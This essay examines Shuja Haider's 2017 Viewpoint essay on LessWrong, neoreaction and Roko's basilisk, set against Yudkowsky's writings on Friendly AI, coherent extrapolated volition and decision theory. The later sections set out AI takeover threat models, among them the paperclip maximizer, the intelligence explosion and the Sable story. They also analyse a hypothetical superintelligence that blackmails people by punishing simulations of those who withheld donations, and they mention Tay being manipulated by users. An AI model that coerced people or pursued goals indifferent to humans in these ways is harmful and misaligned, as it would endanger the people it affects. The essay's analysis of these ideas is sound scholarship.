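# Shuja Haider's Account of LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roko's Basilisk

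## The 2017 essay and its argument

*The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel* is a long essay about artificial intelligence and the far right by Shuja Haider, a writer and musician based in Brooklyn. He published it in Viewpoint Magazine on 28 March 2017, about two months into Donald Trump's first term as US president. The magazine's editors call their project a "militant research collective" that aims to "reinvent Marxism for our time", and they distinguish it from both a socialist news source and an academic journal. Haider's essay fits that description because it is a political argument against capitalism, which he begins with a quarrel on a web forum.

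Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog for discussing human rationality and AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, anyone with a few points of "karma", the site's measure of standing, can publish there. The appearance of a post on LessWrong therefore doesn't mean that Yudkowsky or the other members agree with it.

Yudkowsky skipped high school and college, Arc reports, and in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The "Singularity" is a predicted break in history caused by smarter-than-human intelligence. Definitions vary, and Haider takes it to mean a future in which AI both surpasses the human mind and merges with it. Yudkowsky first hoped to hasten superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, and later worked on making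 it safe. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, counts him among the key figures behind the ideas of today's AI industry.

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement built on the blogs of Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, and Nick Land, an English philosopher. Its adherents want states to be run like companies. A chief executive would rule, and dissatisfied residents could leave but not vote.

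### From Deep Dream to the basilisk

Haider opens with the time-travel film *Back to the Future, Part II*, in which the hero visits an altered present where a school bully has become, in Haider's words, "a replica of our current president". Haider suggests that a LessWrong user called Roko opened a similar branch in history on 23 July 2010 by posting an argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did too little to bring it about. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk.

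Haider discusses Deep Dream, a Google program that runs a picture through a neural network, a system that learns patterns from examples, and superimposes on the picture whatever the network detects. Google had trained the network on faces and pets, so it found eyes and dogs everywhere. Haider concludes that the "desires, conscious and unconscious" of a machine's makers enter into its development. If so, the politics of Silicon Valley concern everyone. He traces those politics from the "Californian Ideology" to what he calls the "technological authoritarianism" of Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described the Californian Ideology in 1995 as a mixture of New Left utopianism and free-market individualism. Haider considers neoreaction the strangest thing to have grown out of these politics.

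Deep Dream is poor evidence for this. The dogs show which pictures the engineers fed to the network, but little about what the engineers wanted. A reader made a related objection in *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (2018), a discussion of the essay on the community site MetaFilter. The reader argued that researchers value Deep Dream because it treats a network as a limited tool and helps them see how it works inside, which is very different from a machine developing on its own with its makers' urges buried in it. Haider's broader claim, that choices made in building a system shape what it does, could still hold without this example, and he returns to the claim later with better evidence.

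Haider then presents the basilisk as a fable whose moral is "a theory of cause and effect", in which a result "is generated by its own prediction". In his retelling, Roko's post gave the idea of the threat to an AI that did not yet exist, because the AI would one day find the post in its archive. He attributes the same view of the future to Michael Anissimov, a former media director of MIRI, who complained that people think of the future as something that happens to them and not as something they create. But Anissimov's remark amounts to the much more ordinary claim that human choices matter, which one can accept without believing that a prediction has ever brought about what it predicted.

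### Hyperstition and the view of capital as an AI

Haider writes that English has no word for this kind of causation, but Land had coined one, "hyperstition", in the 1990s. Land was then teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant were the leading figures in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that mixed French philosophy with science fiction, jungle music and the horror stories of H.P. Lovecraft. The Orphan Drift Archive quotes Land as explaining that hyperstitions are ideas that "function causally to bring about their own reality".

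In this process, someone describes a future, the description attracts belief, fear or money, and people then bring that future about through ordinary actions. Business hype works this way when investors believe in a product that does not exist yet and pay the engineers who then make it.

Haider says the basilisk "isn't just a self-fulfilling prophecy", but the distinction is hard to maintain, because that term ordinarily means a prediction that generates its own result. Land himself defined hyperstition as the "experimental (techno-)science of self-fulfilling prophecies". Zoda (2021), in *Hyperstitional Communication and the Reactosphere*, a master's thesis at Baylor University, quotes that definition from a 2009 interview. In the notes, Zoda traces Haider's explanation of the word, "equipoised between fiction and technology", to the same interview, so the explanation is later than the word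 itself, which was coined in the 1990s.

It is also unclear whether the basilisk qualifies as hyperstition. For the prediction to produce its own result, people would have to build the AI because they had heard of the threat. Haider reports panic and "terrible nightmares" among LessWrong's members, but he names nobody who went to work on superintelligence because of it. Zoda defends a weaker claim, that the basilisk counts as hyperstition because knowing about it changes a person's standing in an imagined future and so frames their present choices, whether or not anyone builds the machine. This is easier to believe, but it reduces the basilisk to a frightening story with some influence on its audience.

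Haider uses the fable to turn to politics. Having introduced Land and Anissimov as theorists of how the future gets made, he asks what future they want, and answers that both are "self-professed neoreactionaries". He then returns to Land's essay "Machinic Desire", which describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. On this view, people who trade, invest and build machines are putting this intelligence together, whatever they think they are doing. Haider comments, "For Land, the Basilisk was already here." The New World sums up the position in Land's own phrase, "capitalism is AI", and connects it with his belief in "retro-causality", causes that lie in the future.

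With this sentence, Haider replaces a threat that most readers will find silly with a condition they live under. Near the end of the essay, he argues that nobody has to wait for a superintelligence, because working people are already "productive machines within a network run by computers". The two stories are similar in that an incomplete machine intelligence has people in the present labouring to complete it.

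Roko's AI and capital, as Land describes it, get their labour in different ways. Roko's AI would rely on a threat, which can reach only people who have heard of it and thought it through. Land's capital needs neither a threat nor anyone's understanding, so a warehouse worker who has never heard of Land serves it as well as Land does. The basilisk alarmed some people on LessWrong because learning of it was supposed to put a person in danger. "Machinic Desire" contains no counterpart to that danger.

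The essay also does not establish that either idea influenced the other. The New World dates "Machinic Desire" to 1993, sixteen years before LessWrong existed, so Land cannot have taken the idea from the forum, and Haider gives no evidence that Roko had read Land. In Haider's account, Land came to neoreaction from French philosophy, by way of Shanghai and Yarvin's blog. Yarvin published his first manifesto in April 2007, two years before LessWrong opened.

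Haider has other evidence for a tie between LessWrong and neoreaction. Some of it is coincidence, such as the blogger Arnold Kling calling Yarvin a "neo-reactionary" in the same week as Roko's post. He also quotes a Breitbart article in which Allum Bokhari and Milo Yiannopoulos said that neoreactionaries had grown "from debates on LessWrong.com". Zoda, a critic of the forum, warns that the article was a transparent attempt to make reactionary thinking attractive and deserves considerable scepticism. The remaining evidence is Anissimov, who did move from MIRI to neoreaction, but Haider himself quotes Yudkowsky as "actively hostile" to the movement. There was therefore some real contact between LessWrong and neoreaction, but the basilisk is linked to Land's theory of capital only by analogy. Haider never tells his readers which kind of link he is describing.

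### Neoreaction and the mainstream

The long middle of the essay is a history of neoreaction, meant to show that the movement is less exotic than it looks. In 2012 Land arranged Yarvin's ideas into a series of essays called "The Dark Enlightenment". He took the distinction between "voice" and "exit" from the political scientist Albert Hirschman. Voice means staying in a society and taking part in its politics, and exit means leaving for another. Land prefers exit, and Haider reports that he offers white flight, the move of prosperous white families to the suburbs, as a provisional example. Other versions include bitcoin, floating cities beyond any state's jurisdiction and, Haider adds half-jokingly, Musk's plans for Mars.

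Haider then looks for the same ideas in the mainstream. Trump promised to run the country as he had run his company, and Woodrow Wilson had proposed something similar in an 1887 essay on administration. In 1994, *The New Republic* published excerpts from *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray attributed the economic disadvantages of minorities to lower cognitive ability. Land's own racial theory, which he named "hyperracism", treats a person's social and economic position as a good proxy for intelligence. Haider sees this as the ordinary belief in meritocracy, except that Land "admits its implications" and liberals do not. If people deserve their place in the market, he reasons, it is easy to conclude that the poor are poor by nature.

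The examples show that magazines with large readerships printed such views well before neoreaction existed, but not that market society requires them. Someone can defend markets because they produce goods cheaply and still believe that luck decides who ends up poor, without concealing any such view. Haider's thesis depends on this kind of position being unstable, which he asserts more than he argues for.

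### Present-day machines and the Asilomar conference

After discussing Land, the essay returns to machine learning and describes harms that had already occurred. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot modelled on a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan began manipulating it, and by the afternoon it was denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Haider also cites the news organisation ProPublica's study of an algorithm for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which found that the algorithm wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. He also cites a report from the Artificial Intelligence Now symposium, which warned that AI systems may reflect any bias in the data they receive, and that the resulting discrimination could be harder to see than human prejudice.

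"Machine learning is a case of Land's hyperstition," Haider writes, because the programmer's values shape the machine's output. Tay is an odd example of this, since hostile strangers prompted its worst remarks against its builders' wishes. The reoffending scores are stronger evidence, because they affect people's lives and can be biased without a malicious or neoreactionary designer. But this also makes them an awkward fit for the lineage the essay traces, because a biased score would be just as harmful if Land and Yarvin had never written anything.

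Haider considers the left-wing accelerationists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who proposed in 2013 to use capitalism's technology for egalitarian ends. He finds the aim worthy but less urgent than the question "who owns the existing machines, here and now, and who builds them?" He cites Oxfam's figure that eight men owned as much wealth as half the world's population, and a Tesla worker who described working for a company of the future under the conditions of the past.

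The essay's last scene is a conference on AI at Asilomar in California, which Haider wrongly places "in February". According to the organisers' schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, after a workshop that began on 3 January. Haider's source was an article in *Wired*, and *Singularity Attacks!* (Metz, 2017), which reposts much of that article, also dates the conference to January. Haider probably took the month from the date of the coverage, since MetaFilter's members were already discussing the article on 11 February, in *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017).

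Some other details changed in Haider's retelling. Haider writes that the economist Andrew McAfee dismissed "Terminator scenarios" in the conference's opening speech. Metz says only that McAfee spoke on the first day, and Conn lists him on an afternoon panel about the economy. Six other people spoke in the morning, starting with Max Tegmark's welcome remarks. Haider writes that researchers warned McAfee afterwards that he had understated how fast AI would widen class disparities. In Metz's report, they warned him about how many jobs AI would eliminate and how quickly. Haider also leaves out McAfee's view that better education and more support for research and new businesses could reverse the trends.

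None of this affects the figures on middle-class jobs, but it does skew Haider's account of the conference. He uses McAfee to dismiss "time-traveling killer robots" in favour of economics, while the conference covered both economics and superintelligence, which had a whole afternoon in Conn's schedule. Nate Soares of MIRI sat on one of that afternoon's panels, and Yudkowsky had spoken on a panel at the workshop.

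The essay ends with a call to action. If the political class means to keep the machine of capitalism running, Haider writes, "it falls to the rest of us to shut it down."

### Reception

e-flux Conversations' *Neoreactionism*, a notice on an art-world discussion site, recommended the essay as a detailed history of the movement and did not mention LessWrong or the basilisk. It credited Haider with showing that neoreaction is central to the Republican Party, a narrower claim than his, since he finds the same ideas in liberal magazines as well. The excerpt that it reprinted calls Patri Friedman, a promoter of floating cities, Yarvin's "former business partner". Viewpoint's text now has "on-and-off co-conspirator", so the magazine seems to have changed the line after publication.

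The fullest response from readers is the MetaFilter thread of February 2018, a few dozen comments by people who mostly liked the piece. One enjoyed the explanation of the basilisk but did not see the connections between it, neoreaction, the alt-right and capitalism "quite as strongly as the author apparently does". Others objected to the pairing of Musk with Thiel, and one pointed out that Mars would make a poor refuge for billionaires. The comment with the most votes called the essay "basically a precis" of *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by Elizabeth Sandifer. The comparison has some basis, since Sandifer introduces Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land as her three main characters in an excerpt at Eruditorum Press, and all three are prominent in Haider's essay, which does not name her. A second commenter thought the book explained the connections better, while a third was trying to read it and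 found it tedious.

Haider does not seem to have returned to the subject. The later pieces that Popula lists under his name cover topics such as cocktails, country music and a Hindi film. Land has since become much better known. In 2017 Haider found it hard to imagine the broadcaster Tucker Carlson pondering Land's philosophy, but by 2025 Carlson was discussing the CCRU, as Spike Art Magazine noted with some surprise.

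Among academic readers, Zoda made the most use of the essay. He cites it repeatedly, takes a section heading from it and devotes a chapter to the basilisk as "neoreactionary hyperstition". He also presents Haider's analogy as history, writing that Anissimov's break with LessWrong, and his later expulsion from neoreactionary circles, set the stage for the basilisk controversy to have "seismic implications" among right-wing technologists. But the controversy took place in 2010, while Haider dates Anissimov's departure from MIRI to 2013 and Zoda himself dates the expulsion to 2015.

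## Before 2010: Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and the essay's summary of it

Haider describes Yudkowsky's work on AI in about three sentences near the start of the essay. He calls LessWrong a hub for discussing the Singularity, which he defines as including the merging of minds with machines. He writes that Yudkowsky wants to ensure that any future "sentient machine" is interested in "peaceful coexistence with its makers", like the helpful robot in *Terminator 2* rather than the killer in the first film. Yudkowsky had been publishing on the subject for about ten years when Roko wrote his post. Haider's summary leaves out Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking AI dangerous.

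### From hastening the Singularity to Friendly AI

Arc places the young Yudkowsky "on the side of the machines", which he expected to replace people or merge with them and then fill the galaxy. According to *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), a Harper's report on Silicon Valley libertarians, he believed he could bring the Singularity forward by twenty years and save humankind in the process. By the time he founded the Singularity Institute at twenty, he had written papers called "The Plan to Singularity" and "Coding a Transhuman AI".

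In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a document nearly as long as a book, Yudkowsky treated a machine's good behaviour as something engineers would have to design. He defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He meant the definition to cover far more advanced systems as well, since an AI might rewrite itself, add hardware and run on transistors much faster than neurons. Engineers therefore could not rely on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because such safeguards would fail as it improved. They also had to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so its safety had to come from its goals.

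Yudkowsky did not want the machine to copy its programmers' opinions. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side of the road causes more of them, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which is safer and send the cars there. In his view, an ideal Friendly AI would act well "even if all programmers get the Friendly action wrong".

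The 2001 text is fairly hopeful. It considers a sceptic's objection that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might turn the solar system into computer hardware and kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that people recognise this as unfriendly because of their own complicated judgement, and that an AI which fully understood that judgement might need no compromises in its design. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is less hopeful. It calls finding any goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species "the hard part". For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

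In an email that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted in *Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky offered a new chapter to replace the 2001 text as the standard introduction to Friendly AI. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".

### Why an indifferent machine would be dangerous

People usually predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human brains are so alike. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that this fails for AI, because two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He gave Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, a computer program whose face shows ordinary human disgust, as an example of this mistake. He also cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, in which people read stories about "Uncomp", a computer with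 sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and still imagined it as rather like a person.

The paperclip maximizer is the best-known illustration of what such a mind might do. Harper's credits it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence whose top goal was to manufacture paperclips. Yudkowsky used the example in a numbered argument he put to the economist Bryan Caplan, and Caplan (2016) quoted it in his reply.

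The argument starts from the claim that intelligence can serve any goal. Being good at achieving goals doesn't give a machine kind ones, so a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips. Yudkowsky then points out that such a machine "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms", which it could turn into paperclips. Leaving people alive would mean making fewer paperclips, so the machine would kill them.

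The argument also needs the machine to become much more capable than the people around it, since so far someone could still switch it off. Yudkowsky (2007) explained how that might happen in "Three Major Singularity Schools". A mind that makes itself smarter can use the added intelligence to make itself smarter again. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further events each event sets off. If every improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in all and the process dies out. At 1.0006, the expected number has no limit, and growth continues until the laws of physics stop it.

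Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and it is hard to see why they would be. The feedback loop is much easier to doubt. Harper's reported in 2015 that AI researchers had not agreed on whether such an intelligence explosion was possible. If machines improved slowly, or many of them improved at similar rates, people would have time to notice a bad goal and correct it.

Yudkowsky agrees with critics that a superintelligence would know that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips, but he doesn't think this knowledge would help. The machine would act on the goal in its code, and that goal would take its makers' wishes into account only if they had managed to write it that way.

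### Coherent extrapolated volition

If a machine will pursue its goal this thoroughly, someone has to decide what the goal should be and whose values it should reflect. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, which he explained with an example. A man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision but leave him disappointed. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

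CEV extends this to all of humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wished to be and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes coincided.

Much of the paper is about how the extrapolation could go wrong. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or contradictory, which he calls "muddle". They may also be at such a "distance" that the person today couldn't understand them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a majority vote. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

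The builders would therefore choose a procedure for determining the AI's values instead of choosing the values directly. This only partly keeps their politics out of the AI's goal, because somebody still has to make value judgements about whose wishes count, how to weigh them and how far to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky allowed the procedure to rewrite itself, but the first rewrite would follow rules that the builders had chosen.

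Harper's doubted that even one person's wishes could cohere in this way. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the idea's main problems that human values may not converge and that it would be very difficult to program. The same entry reports that Yudkowsky considered the paper obsolete almost immediately because it confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a pleasant place to live. The paper still circulated on LessWrong, and Roko drew on CEV in his 2010 post.

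### Haider's summary compared with the texts

Haider quotes "New Enlightenment" correctly. Yudkowsky told the Harper's reporter in the summer of 2013 that the old Enlightenment had finished its work by producing science, and that "the next part of the Enlightenment project" was now under way. But Haider calls the neoreactionary term "Dark Enlightenment" a "distorted echo" of Yudkowsky's vision. Land published his essays under that title in 2012, a year before the interview and more than two years before Harper's printed it, so the title can't echo this remark.

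Haider's description of LessWrong as "overseen" by Yudkowsky was out of date by 2017. Yudkowsky had largely stopped posting there, and other members had taken over running the site.

The merging of minds and machines is mainly a theme of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google engineering director, who predicts that people will blend with their machines around 2045. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in the "Accelerating Change" school, which expects technology to advance along smooth curves that allow fairly precise predictions. He placed himself and the mathematician I. J. Good in the "Intelligence Explosion" school, which expects the feedback loop to break those curves. He complained about writers who mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste", as Haider's definition more or less does. LessWrong's own entry on the Singularity says the term has several meanings and follows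 Yudkowsky's division into schools.

Haider's summary overemphasizes merging with machines. The young Yudkowsky did imagine this as one possible future, and in 2007 he still mentioned brain-computer interfaces as a way to start an intelligence explosion. But his work on Friendly AI concerns a machine that is separate from people and much more powerful than they are.

"Sentient" is a bigger error, because it adds a condition that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require. His 2001 definition requires only that a system make plans in pursuit of goals, and in 2004 he wrote that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". A machine could turn the planet into paperclips without feeling anything. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the safety of machines and their moral status as separate questions. Yudkowsky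 wrote in December 2008 blog posts on "nonsentient optimizers" that he would rather the first superintelligence were not sentient, since making a new person brings duties towards that person.

"Peaceful coexistence" suggests two sides with separate interests who agree to leave each other alone. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that stories about humans and AIs as enemies or allies come from human social instincts and are poor guides to how an AI would behave. He also wanted much more than coexistence. One of his short summaries of Friendliness included an end to "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" for everyone, not only the AI's makers.

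The Terminator comparison has some basis in Yudkowsky's early work. In the 2001 text, he calls Skynet, the AI that runs the war in the films, "obviously unFriendly". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction on Kurzweil's website, uses *Terminator* and *The Matrix* in the same way. But in a 2007 post Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence and complained that people hear about advanced AI and immediately think of the Terminator. According to Harper's, the source for Haider's "New Enlightenment" quotation, the danger doesn't require anything as misanthropic as Skynet, "only indifference to humanity".

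The good robot in *Terminator 2* is also a poor match for Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. It obeys a boy's orders, but Yudkowsky warned that a genie that simply follows orders can be deadly. A reader who knows only Haider's version would conclude that Yudkowsky fears a cruel machine and hopes for a loyal one.

### How makers' values get into machines

Haider never mentions a deeper difference between his view and Yudkowsky's. He writes that the desires of a machine's makers are "inevitably implicated" in its development. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that without a technical solution, the intentions of a superintelligence's designer "will be irrelevant to the outcome". Both claims can be true, because Haider is describing influence and Yudkowsky is describing control, and makers can easily influence a machine without controlling it.

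Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter includes a story about US Army researchers who supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos with tanks and 50 without. The network then sorted another 100 photos perfectly, but the Pentagon found it useless. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story may be apocryphal, though he considered this kind of failure a real problem with neural networks. The researchers' choice of photos shaped what the network learned, as Haider would expect, but they had not intended it to learn to recognise the weather.

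Haider's own examples fit this pattern. Microsoft wanted Tay to be harmless, and the designers of the reoffending scores presumably wanted accurate predictions, but people's prejudices got into both systems and neither turned out as its makers intended.

Yudkowsky also accepts that makers can put their politics into a machine on purpose, which is the closest he comes to Haider's worry. In the 2008 chapter, he imagines programmers who build an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism or some other favourite system because they expect it to make people happy. The AI would carry on with that policy even if everyone were miserable, because the programmers would have given it the policy as its goal instead of happiness.

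Haider and Yudkowsky still disagree about whose machines are dangerous. Near the end of the essay Haider writes, "The further right Silicon Valley shifts, the more dangerous their machines will become." That is plausible for software that scores defendants or mines data for intelligence agencies, because its owners decide what it is for and whom to use it on. If Yudkowsky is right, it would not hold for a superintelligence, because a kind socialist who specified its goal wrongly could build the same paperclip maximizer as a neoreactionary.

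The makers' politics would matter again once someone had solved the technical problem, because the makers could then choose what the machine pursued. Yudkowsky saw this in 2004, when he compared builders of AI with revolutionaries and wrote that most revolutionaries fail at "being nice" even when they win. Haider could accept all of this and keep his case against existing machines, but he would have to stop treating the politics of a machine's makers as a measure of how dangerous it is.

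### Yudkowsky's position in 2025

Watkins wrote in October 2025 that Yudkowsky had "dramatically changed his mind". His view of what people should do has changed the most. The contents page of the 2001 text marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus sign. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Haider's summary no longer fits Yudkowsky, who is now trying to prevent anyone from building the superintelligence he once hoped to make friendly.

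His account of the danger has changed much less. The Spectator's review of the book describes an AI to which humans are irrelevant, and repeats his line that they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The book supports the idea of a sudden leap by comparing transistors, which can switch a billion times a second, with human synapses, which fire at most 100 times a second. A machine might therefore do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. The figures suggest that a machine could think very quickly, but they are little evidence that it could keep making itself smarter.

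The book also tells the story of Sable, an imaginary AI running on 200,000 chips that causes the end of humanity. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, notes that the authors often use fairy tales, parables and science fiction. It finds these stories generally plausible on their face, and concedes that it is hard to argue any other way about a machine that may never exist. Still, Yudkowsky's own warning against treating fiction as evidence applies to Sable as much as to the Terminator.

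## July 2010: Roko's post, Yudkowsky's reply and the essay's retelling

According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the website RationalWiki, Roko was a prolific and respected member of LessWrong and an intern at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2010. The article is scornful of LessWrong but preserves long extracts from Roko's writing. On 22 July he described donors to the institute who believed its work was the most important in the world and wanted to give it everything they could, but felt guilty about neglecting the people close to them. Some had partners who threatened to leave over the money. The next day he proposed a solution in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick".

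### The threat and the lottery ticket

The famous threat takes up about a paragraph of the post. Roko imagined that things had gone well and humanity had built a superintelligence guided by CEV, meaning humanity's considered wishes. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI could save many lives by arriving a little sooner. Roko suggested that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would arrive earlier.

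On this reasoning, people who had never thought about existential risk would be safe and enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while the same world might be a living hell for the less generous half of those who had tried to help. Giving more out of fear might not help, Roko wrote, because the AI would be even more likely to punish someone who thought that way. He called this unjust but consistent with utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good and harm they do.

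The donors might be long dead by then, so the AI would punish simulations of them. The threat could deter only someone who cared about a simulated copy of themselves as much as they cared about themselves, but many people on LessWrong thought it reasonable to care that much.

Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket will therefore win in some branch. Roko argued that a donor who had firmly committed to giving all the winnings to AI research would satisfy the AI for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

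Many later accounts treat the post as an appeal for money. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* cites an exchange in the comments that suggests the opposite. A commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates instead of donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" and wanted to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out such threats. He argued that nobody should build an AI guided by CEV because it would torture its own supporters. The lottery ticket is advice on satisfying the AI, but someone can oppose building such a machine and still want insurance in case others build it.

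### Timeless decision theory

Roko used timeless decision theory to explain why a machine would punish people over something that was already finished. Yudkowsky had developed the theory to deal with cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

In this game, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, players should consider only what their own choice will cause. Defecting then looks better whatever the other player does, since it pays $15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing. Both players therefore defect and get $1 each.

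If the players are exact copies of each other, they will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Under timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of every copy or accurate model of its reasoning, so both copies cooperate and get $10 each. Under causal decision theory, both should still defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

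A good prediction can take the place of a copy. In Newcomb's problem, a nearly perfect predictor called Omega lets a player take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. Omega has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed, and gets $1,000, while a timeless reasoner takes only the closed box and gets $1 million.

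Although Omega fills the box before the player chooses, the player's reasoning can still matter. This makes it possible to imagine a bargain between a person today and a machine that does not exist yet. But the theory was incomplete. Yudkowsky's paper on it is about 120 pages long but leaves the formal presentation of the algorithm for later.

### Acausal blackmail

Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the victim can predict the threatener, without any communication between them. *Roko's basilisk* traces the idea to a LessWrong post that Stuart Armstrong wrote in March 2010, after Yudkowsky had described it at a workshop. In Roko's version, a donor predicts that a future AI will punish people who hold back money, and so pays. The AI carries out the threat against those who don't pay because otherwise nobody could have predicted that it would.

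Whether such a threat is worth making depends on how the victim responds. In the following example, with invented numbers, the AI gains 10 if the victim complies and loses 1 if it carries out a punishment.

| | The AI threatens | The AI does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The person always refuses | −1 | 0 |
| The person yields to threats | +10 | 0 |

If the person always refuses, the AI has to carry out a punishment that leaves it worse off, so it does better by making no threat. If the person yields, the AI gains 10 without punishing anyone. A reputation for refusing is therefore a good defence, provided the AI can predict the refusal.

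The AI may be unsure what the person will do. If it expects them to yield with probability *p*, a threat gains it 10*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 11*p* − 1, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than 1/11. If punishing people took little effort and the prize were valuable, the AI would have reason to threaten people who will probably refuse. Someone who would never yield could also suffer if the AI treated everyone alike and enough of the others yielded.

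*Roko's basilisk* answers that an AI that can't predict a person's refusal doesn't have an accurate enough simulation of that person, so punishing the simulation wouldn't punish the person. This is a fair answer to Roko's scenario, in which the victims are copies, but it would not protect someone still alive when the AI arrived.

### Yudkowsky's reply

According to Haider, Yudkowsky replied the next day. After calling Roko an idiot, he wrote in capitals that people should not think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail them. He said that such thinking was the only thing that could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through on the blackmail. An AI gains nothing by punishing people who have not modelled it closely enough for its decision to affect theirs.

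Yudkowsky then recommended a general policy of accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. He called this an "obvious equilibrium", meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. The AI has no reason to threaten people who ignore threats, and those people have no reason to change their policy if it doesn't threaten them. He admitted that he couldn't yet prove this formally.

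If any acausal trade turned out to be worth making, Yudkowsky wanted people to leave it to a Friendly AI. He added that the Friendly AI could probably also cancel out the effects of anyone who acted on real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would gain by attempting it. He ended by explaining why he was banning the post and, in parentheses, why he had used capital letters for what sounded like "a random crazy idea".

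The reply is easy to misread because Yudkowsky argued against the threat while sounding terrified of it. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough to put themselves in danger, and he wasn't sure that he knew enough himself. But he also wrote that it took cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". He later said on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's claim about CEV, but had worried that some unknown variant might work. Someone certain to ignore blackmail could think about it safely, so his warning makes most sense as protection for people who might give in.

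### Objections to the basilisk

Yudkowsky gave a calmer explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that the most obvious objection is that a punishment can't change the past. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not. In the example above, it would lose 1 by punishing someone and gain nothing. An AI that followed causal decision theory would never do this, and a donor who understood how it reasoned would have nothing to fear.

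This objection doesn't rule out the threat under every decision theory. Yudkowsky pointed out that most arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma also count against the objection, because they deny that an agent should consider only what its choice will cause.

He therefore added that nobody in 2010 could know how a machine that no one had designed would reason, whereas two copies can cooperate because each knows how the other reasons. The AI would also have a reason to bluff, since it would do best if people believed in the punishment and complied, while it never used resources to punish those who didn't. A victim would have to know the machine well enough to be sure it wasn't bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this blackmail, even on purpose. He concluded that, so far as he knew, "Roko's Basilisk does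 not work".

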